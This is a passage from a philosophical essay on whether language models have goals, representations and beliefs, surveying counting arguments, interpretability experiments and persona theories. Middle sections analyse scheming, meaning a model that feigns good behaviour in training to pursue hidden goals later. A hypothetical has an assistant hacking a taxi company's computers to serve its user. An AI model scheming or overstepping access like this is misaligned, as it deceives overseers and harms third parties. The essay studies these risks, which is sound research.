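If the program requests 10 plans, it will pick a careful operation about 65% of the time and an ordinary one about 35%. If it requests 100,000, it will almost certainly receive and pick a cleaning plan. The inner objective is the same in both cases, but the program's behavior depends on which plans the language model tends to write and how many the classifier scores. Belrose and Pope add that requesting even more plans would not lead the program to blackmail the hospital's administrator into cancelling surgery. The classifier learned from records of past operations, so it gives its best scores to plans that exaggerate features such as checking and cleaning.

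The example shows that finding a component that scores outcomes isn't enough to establish a system's goal. It is less convincing as an argument that no system has a goal that causes its behaviour. The language model in the hospital program writes its plans without information about how the classifier will score them. A planner that revised each plan to remove whatever raised its score would come closer to pursuing a low score. Belrose and Pope expect real inner planners to have the same basic dynamics as the hospital program, since these too would use a classifier's scores to select among computations, but this prediction about networks could be wrong.

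Belrose and Pope's other main argument draws on Fodor's question of whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. The small black dots in a frog's surroundings are usually flies, so frogs with either goal would catch the same number, and natural selection could not favour one goal over the other. Fodor thought there had to be a fact about which goal a frog had, and he took this to be a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope follow the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, who thinks the mistake was to assume that the frog had a goal with precise content. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behaved well in the situations they were likely to meet, and Belrose and Pope say that training likewise only has to produce models that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

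However, a goal can be imprecise and still be real, just as a mountain is real even though nobody can say exactly where it ends. Some theories also narrow down what a state could represent. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Karen Neander's view that toads have states that represent small, dark, moving objects, because responding to such objects helped toads catch flies. Good behavior in the situations a system is likely to meet also gives little reassurance. A frog would go hungry in a tank of black pellets, and safety researchers worry about what models will do when their situation changes in a similar way.

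Belrose and Pope also argue that behaviour is more basic than goals, because an agent's goal can't change without changing what it would do in some possible situation. They would presumably say that the two descriptions in the umbrella example don't differ in any way that matters. But even if goals and behaviour always change together, the goal might still explain the behaviour. Similarly, the inside of a lock can't change shape without changing which keys would open it, but the shape still explains why a key works.

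### Does rejecting goals mean rejecting representations?

The frog argument applies to more than goals. Belrose and Pope think that no representation has a precise content, because representations are abstractions that people draw from "regularities in behavior". If that is a reason to reject a model's goals, it is also a reason to reject its representations, and therefore its beliefs. Their view would then be a general antirealism about mental states. Paul and Patricia Churchland, whom they mention as sympathetic, do hold such a view, as does Rosenberg. Belrose and Pope also mention Dennett, but he thinks the patterns are real for both beliefs and goals.

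It is also unclear what they mean when they talk about goals. Belrose has described goals as "just somewhat useful fictions" for predicting behaviour, and warned that people who take them too seriously will be misled. She has also said that she and Pope were not ruling out AIs that are well described as having goals. Calling goals fictions suggests fictionalism, on which "the model wants her to catch her flight" is literally false. If the description can be accurate, her view is closer to reductionism, which is inconsistent with fictionalism about the same sentence.

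A selective view could rely on the other two arguments instead. Neither the resources a goal slot would need nor the behaviour of the hospital program is relevant to whether a pattern of activations represents a departure time. Someone could therefore say that models have representations, because these are useful in nearly every task, but not goals, because a separate goal would need too many resources.

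A selective realist would have to apply the same standard to representations and goals. A representation doesn't need its own place in the network, just as a belief doesn't on Egan's account, so a goal doesn't need one either. The fair test is to change the state that carries the goal and see whether this has effects that other changes would not, such as redirecting the model's plans towards a new outcome across many tasks. The argument about cost doesn't establish whether any state would pass this test.

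### Counting possible schemers

Belrose and Pope attacked goal realism because of its role in an argument about scheming. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out this counting argument in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023):

1. A model that does well in training without scheming must have fairly specific goals.
2. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because it behaves well only so that it can pursue that goal later.
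3. So there are more possible schemers that do well in training than possible non-schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope reply with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. Their example is a network trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so a network that gets every example right could still answer the other 99,999,008 problems in 19,999^99,999,008 different ways. Nearly all of those ways get most of the problems wrong. By this reasoning, the network should memorise its examples and fail at everything else, but in experiments such networks learn to solve new problems.

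Ordinary training finds networks that do well on new examples, but networks that fail on them also exist. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks that got nearly all their training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. The weights of these bad networks were usually close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds.

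Both counting arguments rely on the principle of indifference, which says that people should treat possibilities as equally likely when they have no reason to favour any of them. But the resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and someone draws a straight line across the circle at random. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

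| How to choose the line | Chance that it is longer |
|---|---|
| Join two random points on the edge | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point on a radius, and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle as the line's midpoint | 1/4 |

"At random" doesn't say which method to use, and neither does the idea of picking an AI's goal at random.

The philosopher Michael Huemer tries to save the principle of indifference by restricting it to whatever is most fundamental in an explanation. On his view, if one thing explains another, people should assign equal probabilities to the possibilities for the first and work out the probabilities of the second from those. If goals explain behaviour, this rule seems to allow counting goals but not behaviours. The argument about addition would then fail because it counts behaviours, but the argument about schemers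 might still work. Belrose and Pope reject goal realism to block this defence of the argument about schemers. Belrose has since explained that this rejection is only a fallback, because anyone who rejects the principle of indifference can dismiss the counting argument whatever they think about goals.

They may not need the fallback, because even a goal realist who follows Huemer should not treat all goals as equally likely. Any goals a model has come from its training and weights, which are more fundamental. So the realist should start from the possible settings of the weights and ask which ones training tends to reach. Evan Hubinger gave a related reply to the essay, arguing that many more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complicated ones, so counting settings correctly predicts that networks will learn to add.

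This kind of counting favours schemers only if scheming is simple. A schemer can have a very simple goal, but it also has to work out that it should behave well for now, and then change its behaviour sharply when it sees an opportunity. Belrose and Pope think networks are biased against such sharp changes, and put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* is less dismissive. It argues that counting provides some evidence, but that this evidence is weaker the less the count reflects how developers actually train models. In the discussion below the essay, the author compares goals to legs. Most possible genomes for an animal as intelligent as a mouse would produce one without legs, yet evolution produced legs easily. Nobody could have predicted this by counting genomes without knowing what evolution selects for.

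### Messy goals

Carlsmith thinks a model can have goals without having a goal slot. He distinguishes clean goal-directedness, in which the goal is separate from the abilities that serve it, from messy goal-directedness, which emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires. He places people between the two. Someone walking past a jar of cookies may take one without deciding to, and a bond trader may rely on rules of thumb that would not work for trading cryptocurrency. But people can also reason their way through unfamiliar tasks, and Carlsmith expects AIs that match people across many tasks to be able to do this too.

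So a model could consist largely of heuristics and still have goals. Suppose a chess program has never promoted a pawn to a knight, which is rarely a good move, but does so in the first game where only a knight will win. An observer could predict that move from the goal of winning, but not from a list of the program's previous moves. A reductionist has to explain why the heuristics fit together so well in a new situation. Belrose and Pope propose to predict a model's goals from the behaviour in its training data, but they admit that it is an open question which patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

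Carlsmith also notes that messy goals make scheming less straightforward. If a model's goals are mixed up with its habits and patterns of attention, training could not turn it into a schemer by changing only its goals. A schemer might also do its work worse. He compares two people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Bob would probably do the job worse even if he tried hard, because his compassion would get in the way. A schemer must also base its good behaviour on a calculation that behaving well will serve its goals, so that it can stop when the calculation changes. A model that is helpful largely out of habit doesn't need to make this calculation.

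Someone could therefore be a realist about some goals and not others. They could accept that the taxi assistant has a messy goal of getting the user to her flight, but doubt that any model has the cleaner, longer-term kind of goal that scheming requires. In both cases they would posit only as much goal-directedness as is needed to explain the behaviour, and they would revise their view if a model began to make plans that habits could not explain.

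A system without a precise goal can still be dangerous. Suppose the taxi assistant breaks into the taxi company's computers and sends every free car to its user. It may be aiming to get her to the airport or to earn a high rating, or there may be no fact about which of these is its goal, as with the frog. In each case, the other passengers miss their flights. Belrose and Pope could answer that nothing in the assistant's training makes such a break-in likely. That would be a good answer if true, but it is a claim about how the model will behave in a new situation, and goal reductionism doesn't establish it.

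### Which entity has the beliefs and goals?

Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each conversation involves a different agent raises a question that comes up even for people who accept both beliefs and goals. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask which of the things connected with a language model would have them. They discuss six candidates:

| Candidate | What counts as one mind | Main difficulty |
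|---|---|---|
| Model | The network, wherever it runs | It behaves very differently in different conversations. |
| Physical instance | One piece of hardware running the network | A conversation can move between machines, and one machine can handle many conversations. |
| Virtual instance | The network's processing of one conversation | Its character can change completely partway through. |
| Thread | The whole conversation, even if the company switches models | The new model does not inherit the old one's internal states. |
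| Instance-persona | The part of a conversation in which one persona is active | It can begin its existence with another mind's memories. |
| Model-persona | One persona, in every conversation where the model adopts it | Nothing it learns in one conversation carries over to another. |

Birch, who thinks users project the characters they meet, argues that only the written transcript connects the steps of a conversation.

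Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than the transcript connects the steps. When a model processes a token, it stores some of the results and uses them to process later tokens. Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, has 80 layers, each with 8 channels for passing these results forward. After 100 tokens, it can therefore draw on 80 × 8 × 100 = 64,000 stored signals, each consisting of 128 numbers. Some of these signals seem to carry plans. When researchers asked Claude to continue a poem after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before the model began the next line, which it then ended with that word.

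Birch could reply that the transcript may be all that passes from one machine to another. When a conversation moves, companies usually discard the stored results, and the new machine recomputes them from the transcript. But the same network recomputes nearly the same states, including plans that the transcript doesn't mention yet. A different network might plan a different ending for the poem, which is why Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to Chalmers's thread.

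Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B. They started with a conversation that had led the model to talk as if it were conscious. They then moved the activations stored from its earlier replies about 15% towards the default assistant, without changing the text. When they asked the model ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a language model every time with it. The transcript was the same in both cases, so it can't be the only thing that keeps a character going. They describe the result as preliminary.

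Their two persona views divide minds by character. If the assistant's character gradually changes during a conversation, its values and apparent beliefs may become so different that it makes more sense to speak of a new mind. But people usually say that Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his head, was the same man afterwards, and the new persona, like Gage, keeps its earlier memories. The model-persona view is attractive for a different reason, which is that a user who grows attached to a character, loses her account and later coaxes the same character out of the same model may feel that she has found it again. But on this view, if two users told that character incompatible pieces of news, one mind would believe both.

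Someone could also attribute beliefs to the network and goals to the persona. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that bears on this division. Gilg and colleagues found a direction in a model's activations that tracks which tasks the model prefers. The direction was strongly active for creative writing when the model was the default assistant, and for phishing emails when it was an "evil" persona, so goals seem to vary with the persona. Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction tracking whether the model treats a claim as true also varies with the persona, which counts against the division. But Sturgeon and colleagues found that models playing historical figures mostly kept their own representations of what is true. The division might work for shallow roles and fail for deeper changes of persona.

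### Characters that exist in the conversation

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, argues that Birch looks for the character in the wrong place. Keeling and Street think the character is a pattern in the exchange between the user and one or more models, so it can survive a move to another machine or even to another model, as long as the new model continues the same psychology. They argue that a character can persist while different things produce its behaviour, just as twins take turns living as one magician in the film *The Prestige*.

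They have to explain why the chatbot's character has a mind when the queen that Roberta plays in her game with Callum does not. Roberta's mind explains what the queen does, but they think a chatbot's character has no such player behind it, because several models may contribute to one conversation. They also cite evidence that, outside the chat format, a model behaves much like a base model and shows no coherent psychology.

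They also don't think that users merely project a mind onto the character, as the castaway in the film *Cast Away* does with a volleyball he calls Wilson. Two users who disagree about what a chatbot will say can find out who is right by asking it, but two castaways who disagreed about Wilson's thoughts would have no way to check.

Keeling and Street's position is weakest in its account of the network. They say that the network models the user's state of mind and produces replies that suit the character, but they deny that it has a mind. They can defend this by comparing the network to a brain instead of an actor. A brain does all the processing that a person's beliefs depend on, but the beliefs belong to the person. Similarly, the network would have representations, while only the character would have beliefs and goals. This is a coherent form of selective realism, but Keeling and Street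 would still need to explain why a network that models people in such detail has no beliefs about them.

They also think a character that drifts gradually over a long conversation can remain the same one, as a child remains the same person when she grows up, but that a new character may have replaced it if a single prompt transforms it. On Beckmann and Butlin's instance-persona view, both sudden and gradual changes of persona produce a new mind.

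### The positions and the conditions

| Position | Rule used | Condition most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and Levinstein: representations yes, beliefs and goals undecided | Accept a state if it meets the requirements of the leading theories of that kind of state. | Identifying the accepted posit independently, because one requirement for representations comes from a psychology that includes desires |
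| Belrose and Pope: goals no | Reject a posit if it only summarises behaviour. | Applying the rule evenly, because they describe representations as abstractions from behaviour too |
| Representations yes, goals no, because a goal slot costs too much | Accept only what training has reason to build. | Applying the rule evenly, because a representation does not need a slot either |
| Messy goals yes, scheming goals no | Posit only as much goal-directedness as the behaviour requires. | Accounting for the work of the rejected posit, if models make long-term plans that habits cannot explain |
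| Beckmann and Butlin's persona views: attitudes belong to a persona | Count one mind for each stable and coherent set of dispositions. | Stating the rule in advance, because researchers do not yet know whether personas have definite boundaries |
| Keeling and Street: attitudes belong to the character, not the network | Accept the minds that the best short description of the conversation needs. | Accounting for the work of the rejected posit, because the network does the modelling that the character's replies depend on |

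## Evidence that models have representations

Most selective positions on AI models accept representations and differ about goals and beliefs, but Belrose and Pope think representations are abstractions that people draw from behaviour. On their view, a researcher who labels a feature "Golden Gate Bridge" has imposed her own category on a network of numbers. A realist thinks the network had something like that category before anyone looked for it. Researchers can help settle this by changing the numbers behind the feature and seeing how the model responds. If the category were only imposed, they would have no reason to expect any particular response.

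### Harding's conditions and the Othello experiments

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three conditions, each with its own test:

1. Information. The pattern carries information about the property. A researcher trains a probe to read the property from the activations and checks that it beats a suitable baseline.
2. Use. The system uses the information. She removes it from the activations and checks that the system gets worse at its task.
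3. Misrepresentation. The pattern can be wrong. She changes the activations so that the probe reads a property the input does not have, and checks that the system acts as if the input had it.

The best-known experiments of this kind use the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc turns over any opposing discs in a line between it and another disc of its own colour, and a move is legal only if it turns over at least one. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on millions of games, each written as a list of moves such as "D3", with no mention of a board, colours or rules. The model's moves were almost always legal, even after an opening move that the researchers had kept out of its training.

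Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A simple probe, which can only detect directions in the activations, was wrong about a fifth of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. A more flexible probe was wrong only about 2% of the time, so the activations carried the information. To test whether the model used it, the researchers kept the list of moves the same and adjusted the activations until the flexible probe's output showed one disc flipped. The model's predictions then nearly matched the legal moves on the altered board, with about 0.1 errors per position, compared with 2.7 without the adjustment. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

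The altered model was playing on a board that contradicted the model's own list of moves, as Harding's third condition requires. But the researchers had caused the error. A mistake that arose in ordinary play and disappeared when someone corrected the pattern would be better evidence that the pattern can misrepresent.

In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that the simple probe had failed because it used the labels "black" and "white". The model predicts both players' moves, and it represents discs by whether they belong to the player who moves next. With the labels "mine" and "theirs", the simple probe was almost always right, and adding a single direction to the activations was enough to flip a disc in the model's representation of the board.

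A realist can point out that the researchers had to revise their first categories because they didn't fit the network. However, anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "black" into "mine", so the flexible probe had recovered the same board under a different description. Both descriptions seem to meet Harding's conditions. Saying which one the model really uses requires a further reason, such as that later layers can read a simple direction more easily.

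### A no-miracles argument for interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain networks by the mechanisms inside them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles. Researchers can see every number in a network, but they have to posit features to explain what it does. The case for thinking that there is something to find resembles Putnam's argument about science:

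1. Trained networks succeed on cases that were not in their training data.
2. They can do this only by exploiting regularities that the new cases share with the old ones. A network trained on random data can memorise it but never learns to generalise.
3. If nothing inside the network reflected those regularities, its success on new cases would be a miracle.
4. So a network that generalises contains internal structure, made up of computations over learned representations, that explains its success.
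5. An explanation of the network is faithful to the extent that it matches this structure step by step, as well as giving the same outputs.

The argument gives strong reason to think that a network that generalises contains some structure, but this may not be the structure that researchers describe. It supports less than Putnam's argument would, because the success belongs to the network and not to a theory about it. A watch that keeps time must contain a mechanism, but a child's account of the mechanism may still be wrong. To support her own description, a researcher needs a second argument, from the success of the predictions and interventions she bases on it.

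Step 4 could also fail if people can't understand the structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the field depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which says that humans can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. They also accept that models sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics.

Step 5 needs there to be one structure to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a case that puts this in doubt. Two teams studied the same small network, which had learned a mathematical task, and published explanations that each looked valid, although the mechanisms they proposed were inconsistent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend choosing between such rivals by their virtues, such as accuracy, simplicity and success on new cases. They also favour explanations that are hard to vary. If Acc(E)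 is the probability that explanation E gives to the data, and k(E) is its complexity, E is hard to vary when every small change to it lowers

log Acc(E) − k(E)

This rules out explanations patched to fit awkward results. More than one explanation may remain, because two very different explanations can each be better than any similar explanation. Simplicity doesn't always settle the choice, since one explanation can involve fewer things while another takes fewer words to state.

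### Two sets of directions for the same activations

The problem of rival descriptions already arises with two numbers. Suppose one layer of the taxi assistant had only two units, and a researcher recorded their activations in three conversations. She could describe them with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), or with (1, 1) and (1, −1):

| Activations | Amounts of (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Amounts of (1, 1) and (1, −1) |
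|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| (2, 2) | 2 and 2 | 2 and 0 |
| (4, 0) | 4 and 0 | 2 and 2 |

Both sets reproduce the data exactly, so the recorded numbers give no reason to prefer either set. One researcher might call the first pair "early flight" and "heavy traffic", while another might call the second pair "has to leave early" and "because of the flight more than the traffic".

There are endless alternatives like this. If the columns of D are the directions and a lists the amounts, the activations are x = Da. For any grid of numbers M that has an inverse,

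x = Da = (DM)(M⁻¹a)

so the directions in DM, with the amounts M⁻¹a, do just as well.

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to narrow the choice by selecting descriptions in which few directions are active at once. That doesn't help in the table, because each set needs five non-zero amounts. It would help if most conversations involved either an early flight or heavy traffic but rarely both, since the first set would then be sparser. But a sparser description is a better guide to the model only if the model stores concepts sparsely. Real autoencoders also have far more directions than the layer has units, so a single set of directions can describe the same activations in several ways. For example, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the point (3, 1) is three of the first plus one of the second, or two of the first plus one of the third.

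Interventions can provide better evidence for choosing between the sets. Suppose that in later layers the first number determines the pickup time and the second determines the route. Moving the activations along (1, 0) then changes only the time, while moving them along (1, 1) changes both, which is a good reason to prefer the first set. But the network could also use one direction from each set, as it would if the time depended on the sum of the two numbers and the route on the second alone.

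### Features that come and go

In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and data can learn different features when only the random starting values change. If autoencoders discover a model's own list of features, each run should produce roughly the same list. In one case, with about 131,000 features from a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. An older kind of autoencoder gave more stable results than a newer one. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

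A realist could reply that the model has more features than any autoencoder can hold, and that each run finds a different sample. If the runs drew at random from a fixed stock, an overlap of 30% would imply a stock of 131,000 / 0.3, or roughly 440,000 features. This may be partly true, but assuming random draws favors the realist, and many of the other 70% could be different decompositions of the same activations, like the two sets in the table. The sensible policy is to believe more firmly in features that recur, and to ask for evidence from interventions before believing in the others.

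### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis picked out spots in its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested so many spots that some were bound to match by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem and a worse one.

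In a small demonstration, researchers replaced the weights of BERT, an early language model, with random numbers. They ran 300 film reviews through it and trained a probe on the activations. The probe predicted better than chance whether a review was positive, because a random network still passes on a scrambled record of the words, and words like "awful" indicate that a review is negative. So a successful probe doesn't show that the model learned anything. Other researchers have found that sparse autoencoders also produce features that look interpretable when applied to untrained language models.

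The obvious remedy is to run the same method on an untrained copy of the network and count only the difference between the two results as evidence. For probes, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that this removes some false discoveries and greatly shrinks other effects. The Othello result still holds after this comparison, because the flexible probe was wrong about a quarter of the time on an untrained network, much more often than on the trained one.

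The worse problem is a lack of identifiability, which means that the evidence doesn't single out one explanation. This can happen in two ways. First, many descriptions may fit everything the researchers observed, as in the table. Researchers can reduce the number by restricting the kinds of description they allow. Second, the network may have several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour. If a ticket and a reminder both give the taxi assistant the departure time, removing either one may leave the booking unchanged, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the one she removed played no part. The remedy is to intervene on more things, including several at once.

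Even methods based on intervention can find explanations in random networks if researchers can match a network to an algorithm in any way they like. If any grouping of a network's states counts as a step, the network trivially follows almost any algorithm. Newman's objection to structural realism raises a similar problem, and one reply is to allow only natural relations. The closest equivalent for networks is to allow only simple patterns, such as directions, that later layers can plausibly read.

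*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes mechanistic interpretability as a kind of scientific realism that seeks the one true algorithm, and prefers to treat explanations as useful models. The paper is right that a realist has to rule out rival descriptions before she believes her own, but she doesn't need to identify everything at once. Li and colleagues could show that the Othello model kept track of a particular square without listing all the model's features. A realist can also believe what the surviving descriptions have in common, much as structural realists believe Fresnel's equations without committing to the ether's existence.

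### Steering as evidence

Ian Hacking's rule is that we should count an entity as real if we can use it to affect other things. By that rule, steering a model with its Golden Gate Bridge feature looks like good evidence that the feature is real. It is weaker evidence that the feature fits its label. Engineers can similarly manipulate holes in a semiconductor, which behave like positively charged particles but are actually missing electrons.

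Steering experiments can give both false positives and false negatives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a finding by Makelov and colleagues that changing activations along a chosen direction can produce the expected answer through a pathway other than the one under study. Removing a pattern the model uses can also seem to have no effect, because other parts of the network compensate.

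An inaccurate estimate of a direction causes further trouble. Suppose the model's own direction for a concept is (1, 0), the researcher's estimate is (0.8, 0.6), and the activations are (5, 0). Removing everything along her estimate subtracts 4 × (0.8, 0.6), which leaves (1.8, −2.4). More than a third of the concept remains, and she has added a large component along another direction. If she subtracts more to remove the rest of the concept, that component grows. A steering experiment is therefore most convincing when the effect is specific, when a random push of the same size has no similar effect, and when she could not get the result just by making the model more likely to say a word.

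### A workspace inside Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., July 2026), from Anthropic, provides the most detailed evidence so far about which representations a language model uses. The research was mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The idea of a workspace comes from a theory of the human brain in which most processing is automatic and a small part of it becomes available for speech, planning and reasoning.

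They looked for states that the model is ready to put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer changes the activations at the end of the network, for the current token and for later ones. They average this over a thousand texts, so that the result reflects what a pattern generally disposes the model to say and not what it happened to say once. If h lists the activations, J is the grid of averaged effects, and W turns final activations into a score for each token, the readout is

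softmax(W · norm(J h))

where "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. This gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. What the researchers call the J-space consists of the activations that one can build from a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

The model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. The researchers then measured the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and swapped them, leaving everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed to "6". Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the answer that matched the swapped-in concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

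Exchanging the animals took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model identifies the animal first and uses it to find the answer. If the direction for "ant" simply contained some of the answer "6", both exchanges should work at the same depth.

The same representation can serve several purposes. Replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China" led the model to give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. The model also has some control over what it represents. When the researchers told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", although the model wrote only the sentence.

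These results would be less interesting if any direction that carried the concept worked equally well. So the researchers took directions for concepts that they had found without the lens, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The inside part carried only about 6–7% of the variation in the first experiment and 10–15% in the second, but it did most of the work:

| Task | Exchange inside the J-space | Exchange outside it | Outside, with the J-space held fixed |
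|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item the model has thought of | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Questions with an unspoken middle step | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The figures in the first row are the share of trials in which the new concept or answer was among the model's top five words. Those in the second row are the share in which it was the top word. The most informative result is in the last column, where the outside part had almost no effect once the researchers stopped it from influencing the J-space.

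Some tasks don't use the J-space at all. Given a passage in Spanish, the model can name the language, give "Hola" as the word for "hello", and continue the passage. The lens showed "Spanish" during all three tasks. After researchers swapped the J-space pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model said that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour", but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The pattern therefore carried the same information in each task, but only the first two relied on it. This illustrates why Harding's second condition has to be separate from her first, and shows that a pattern can meet the second condition for one task and not for another.

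Measurements that don't involve the lens support part of this picture. When the researchers fed the model a blend of two country names, the activations in early layers changed smoothly with the blend. They began to switch sharply from one country to the other a little over a third of the way through the network, where the J-space begins to carry content. The next processing step also amplified lens directions about ten times as much as random ones. A boundary that appears with both methods is less likely to be an artefact, as with Hacking's two microscopes.

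### Replication and limits

Anthropic invited Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, to review the work. Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, reports an attempt by his team to repeat it on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open model. The results varied a good deal:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Exchanging an item the model has chosen to name | Weak but positive effect |
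| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Questions whose middle step is in another language | Replicated |
| Factual questions with an unspoken middle step | Exchanging the final answer always worked better |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda still counts the core claims as replicated, and attributes the failures to possible mistakes by his team or to the weaker model. The factual questions are the most awkward case because they most closely match the spider experiment. He suspects the questions were too easy. The model might get Paris by adding "capital city" to a general direction for Frenchness, without first working out that the country is France. This is plausible, but it means the best evidence for hidden steps in reasoning comes mainly from Claude. Others can now check this in ten more open models, because Neuronpedia, a website for exploring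 the insides of networks, has added the lens for them.

In a new result, his team found that the lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" when Qwen read puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Pushing the activations away from these tokens made the model miss more puns, but the steering was delicate. The researchers had to find the right strength separately for each prompt, pushing at a single position did nothing, and removing the directions had little effect. Nanda thinks the tokens reflect something real in the model, but grants that it is always hard to rule out that steering has just broken the model. He is also cautious about experiments with long answers, because removing the direction for a word may only stop the model from writing that word.

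Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their work. The lens can identify only concepts that are single tokens, so "photosynthesis" shows up as "phot". Some readouts make no sense. The lens finds almost nothing in the first third of the network, and the researchers don't know whether there is anything to find. They can't predict which tasks will use the J-space. The lens also produces a list of words without indicating how they relate, so a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the model has combined them into a claim about spiders.

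Several words on the list may also belong to a single representation. When the model had read only "shark", its readout also contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". For this reason, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the workspace theory of the brain, think the figure of about 25 active concepts is too high. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they and their colleagues estimate that there are one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in all.

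### A rule for choosing among representations

The workspace suggests that selective realists should accept the representations that a model can report, control and reason with. The researchers built the lens to find states the model could report, and then found that the model also reasons with those states and can call them up on request. The lens was not built to fit these predictions, so their success supports this approach more than another demonstration of reporting would. Nanda agrees that the comparison with a workspace made useful predictions, but he warns against reading too much into an interpretation that came partly after the results.

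However, the rule is too narrow as a test of which representations exist. Language models track the length of each line of text so that they can start a new line at the right place. When Claude was just continuing a text, the lens showed no numbers, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model had and used the information in both cases. If the count can also be wrong, it meets Harding's conditions whether or not it enters the workspace. Accepting "spider" but rejecting the line count would mean applying a different standard to each.

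The edge of the workspace also depends partly on the researchers' choices, such as their limit on the number of active directions, which they call "somewhat arbitrary". And because there are more lens directions than dimensions, many different combinations of directions can produce the same activations, as in the example with three directions in two dimensions. Nanda sees nothing "canonical" about the lens and expects that other methods could reach the same states. These are reasons to withhold belief in the exact contents of any one readout, but not to doubt that the model represented the spider, because a vague boundary can still have clear cases on both sides.

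Harding's conditions are the better rule for deciding whether a state is a representation, provided that researchers also run comparisons with untrained networks and rival directions. By that rule, there is good evidence that models represent the Othello board and the unspoken spider, but not yet that most individual autoencoder features are representations. Representations that meet the conditions differ in what the model can do with them, depending on whether they are in the workspace. A model seems to use its line count for only one purpose until someone asks about it, but it can use its representation of France to answer questions about a capital, a language or a continent. This difference matters because a belief has to be available for many purposes at once.

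## Evidence that models have beliefs

A model can represent a claim without taking it to be true. An assistant that reads "if my flight left at eleven, I could sleep late" represents an eleven o'clock departure, but it should not book a taxi for an eleven o'clock flight. To believe that the flight leaves at eleven, it must also treat that claim as true. Some researchers look for an internal state that distinguishes claims a model takes to be true from those it takes to be false. Others ask a model many questions and check whether its answers are consistent with one another in the way a believer's would be.

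### Four standards for a belief representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue for looking inside. Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a model cannot receive the money and may not care about it. On the other hand, researchers can read and change any activation in a model, and restart it with no memory of the last test. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, by which they mean a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false and helps determine the output. They set four standards, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

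1. Accuracy. The tags are mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. True beliefs should help to explain why models perform so well.
2. Coherence. The tags are roughly consistent. A model that tags "Paris is in France" as true should tag "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence should make no difference.
3. Uniformity. One method of reading the tags works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
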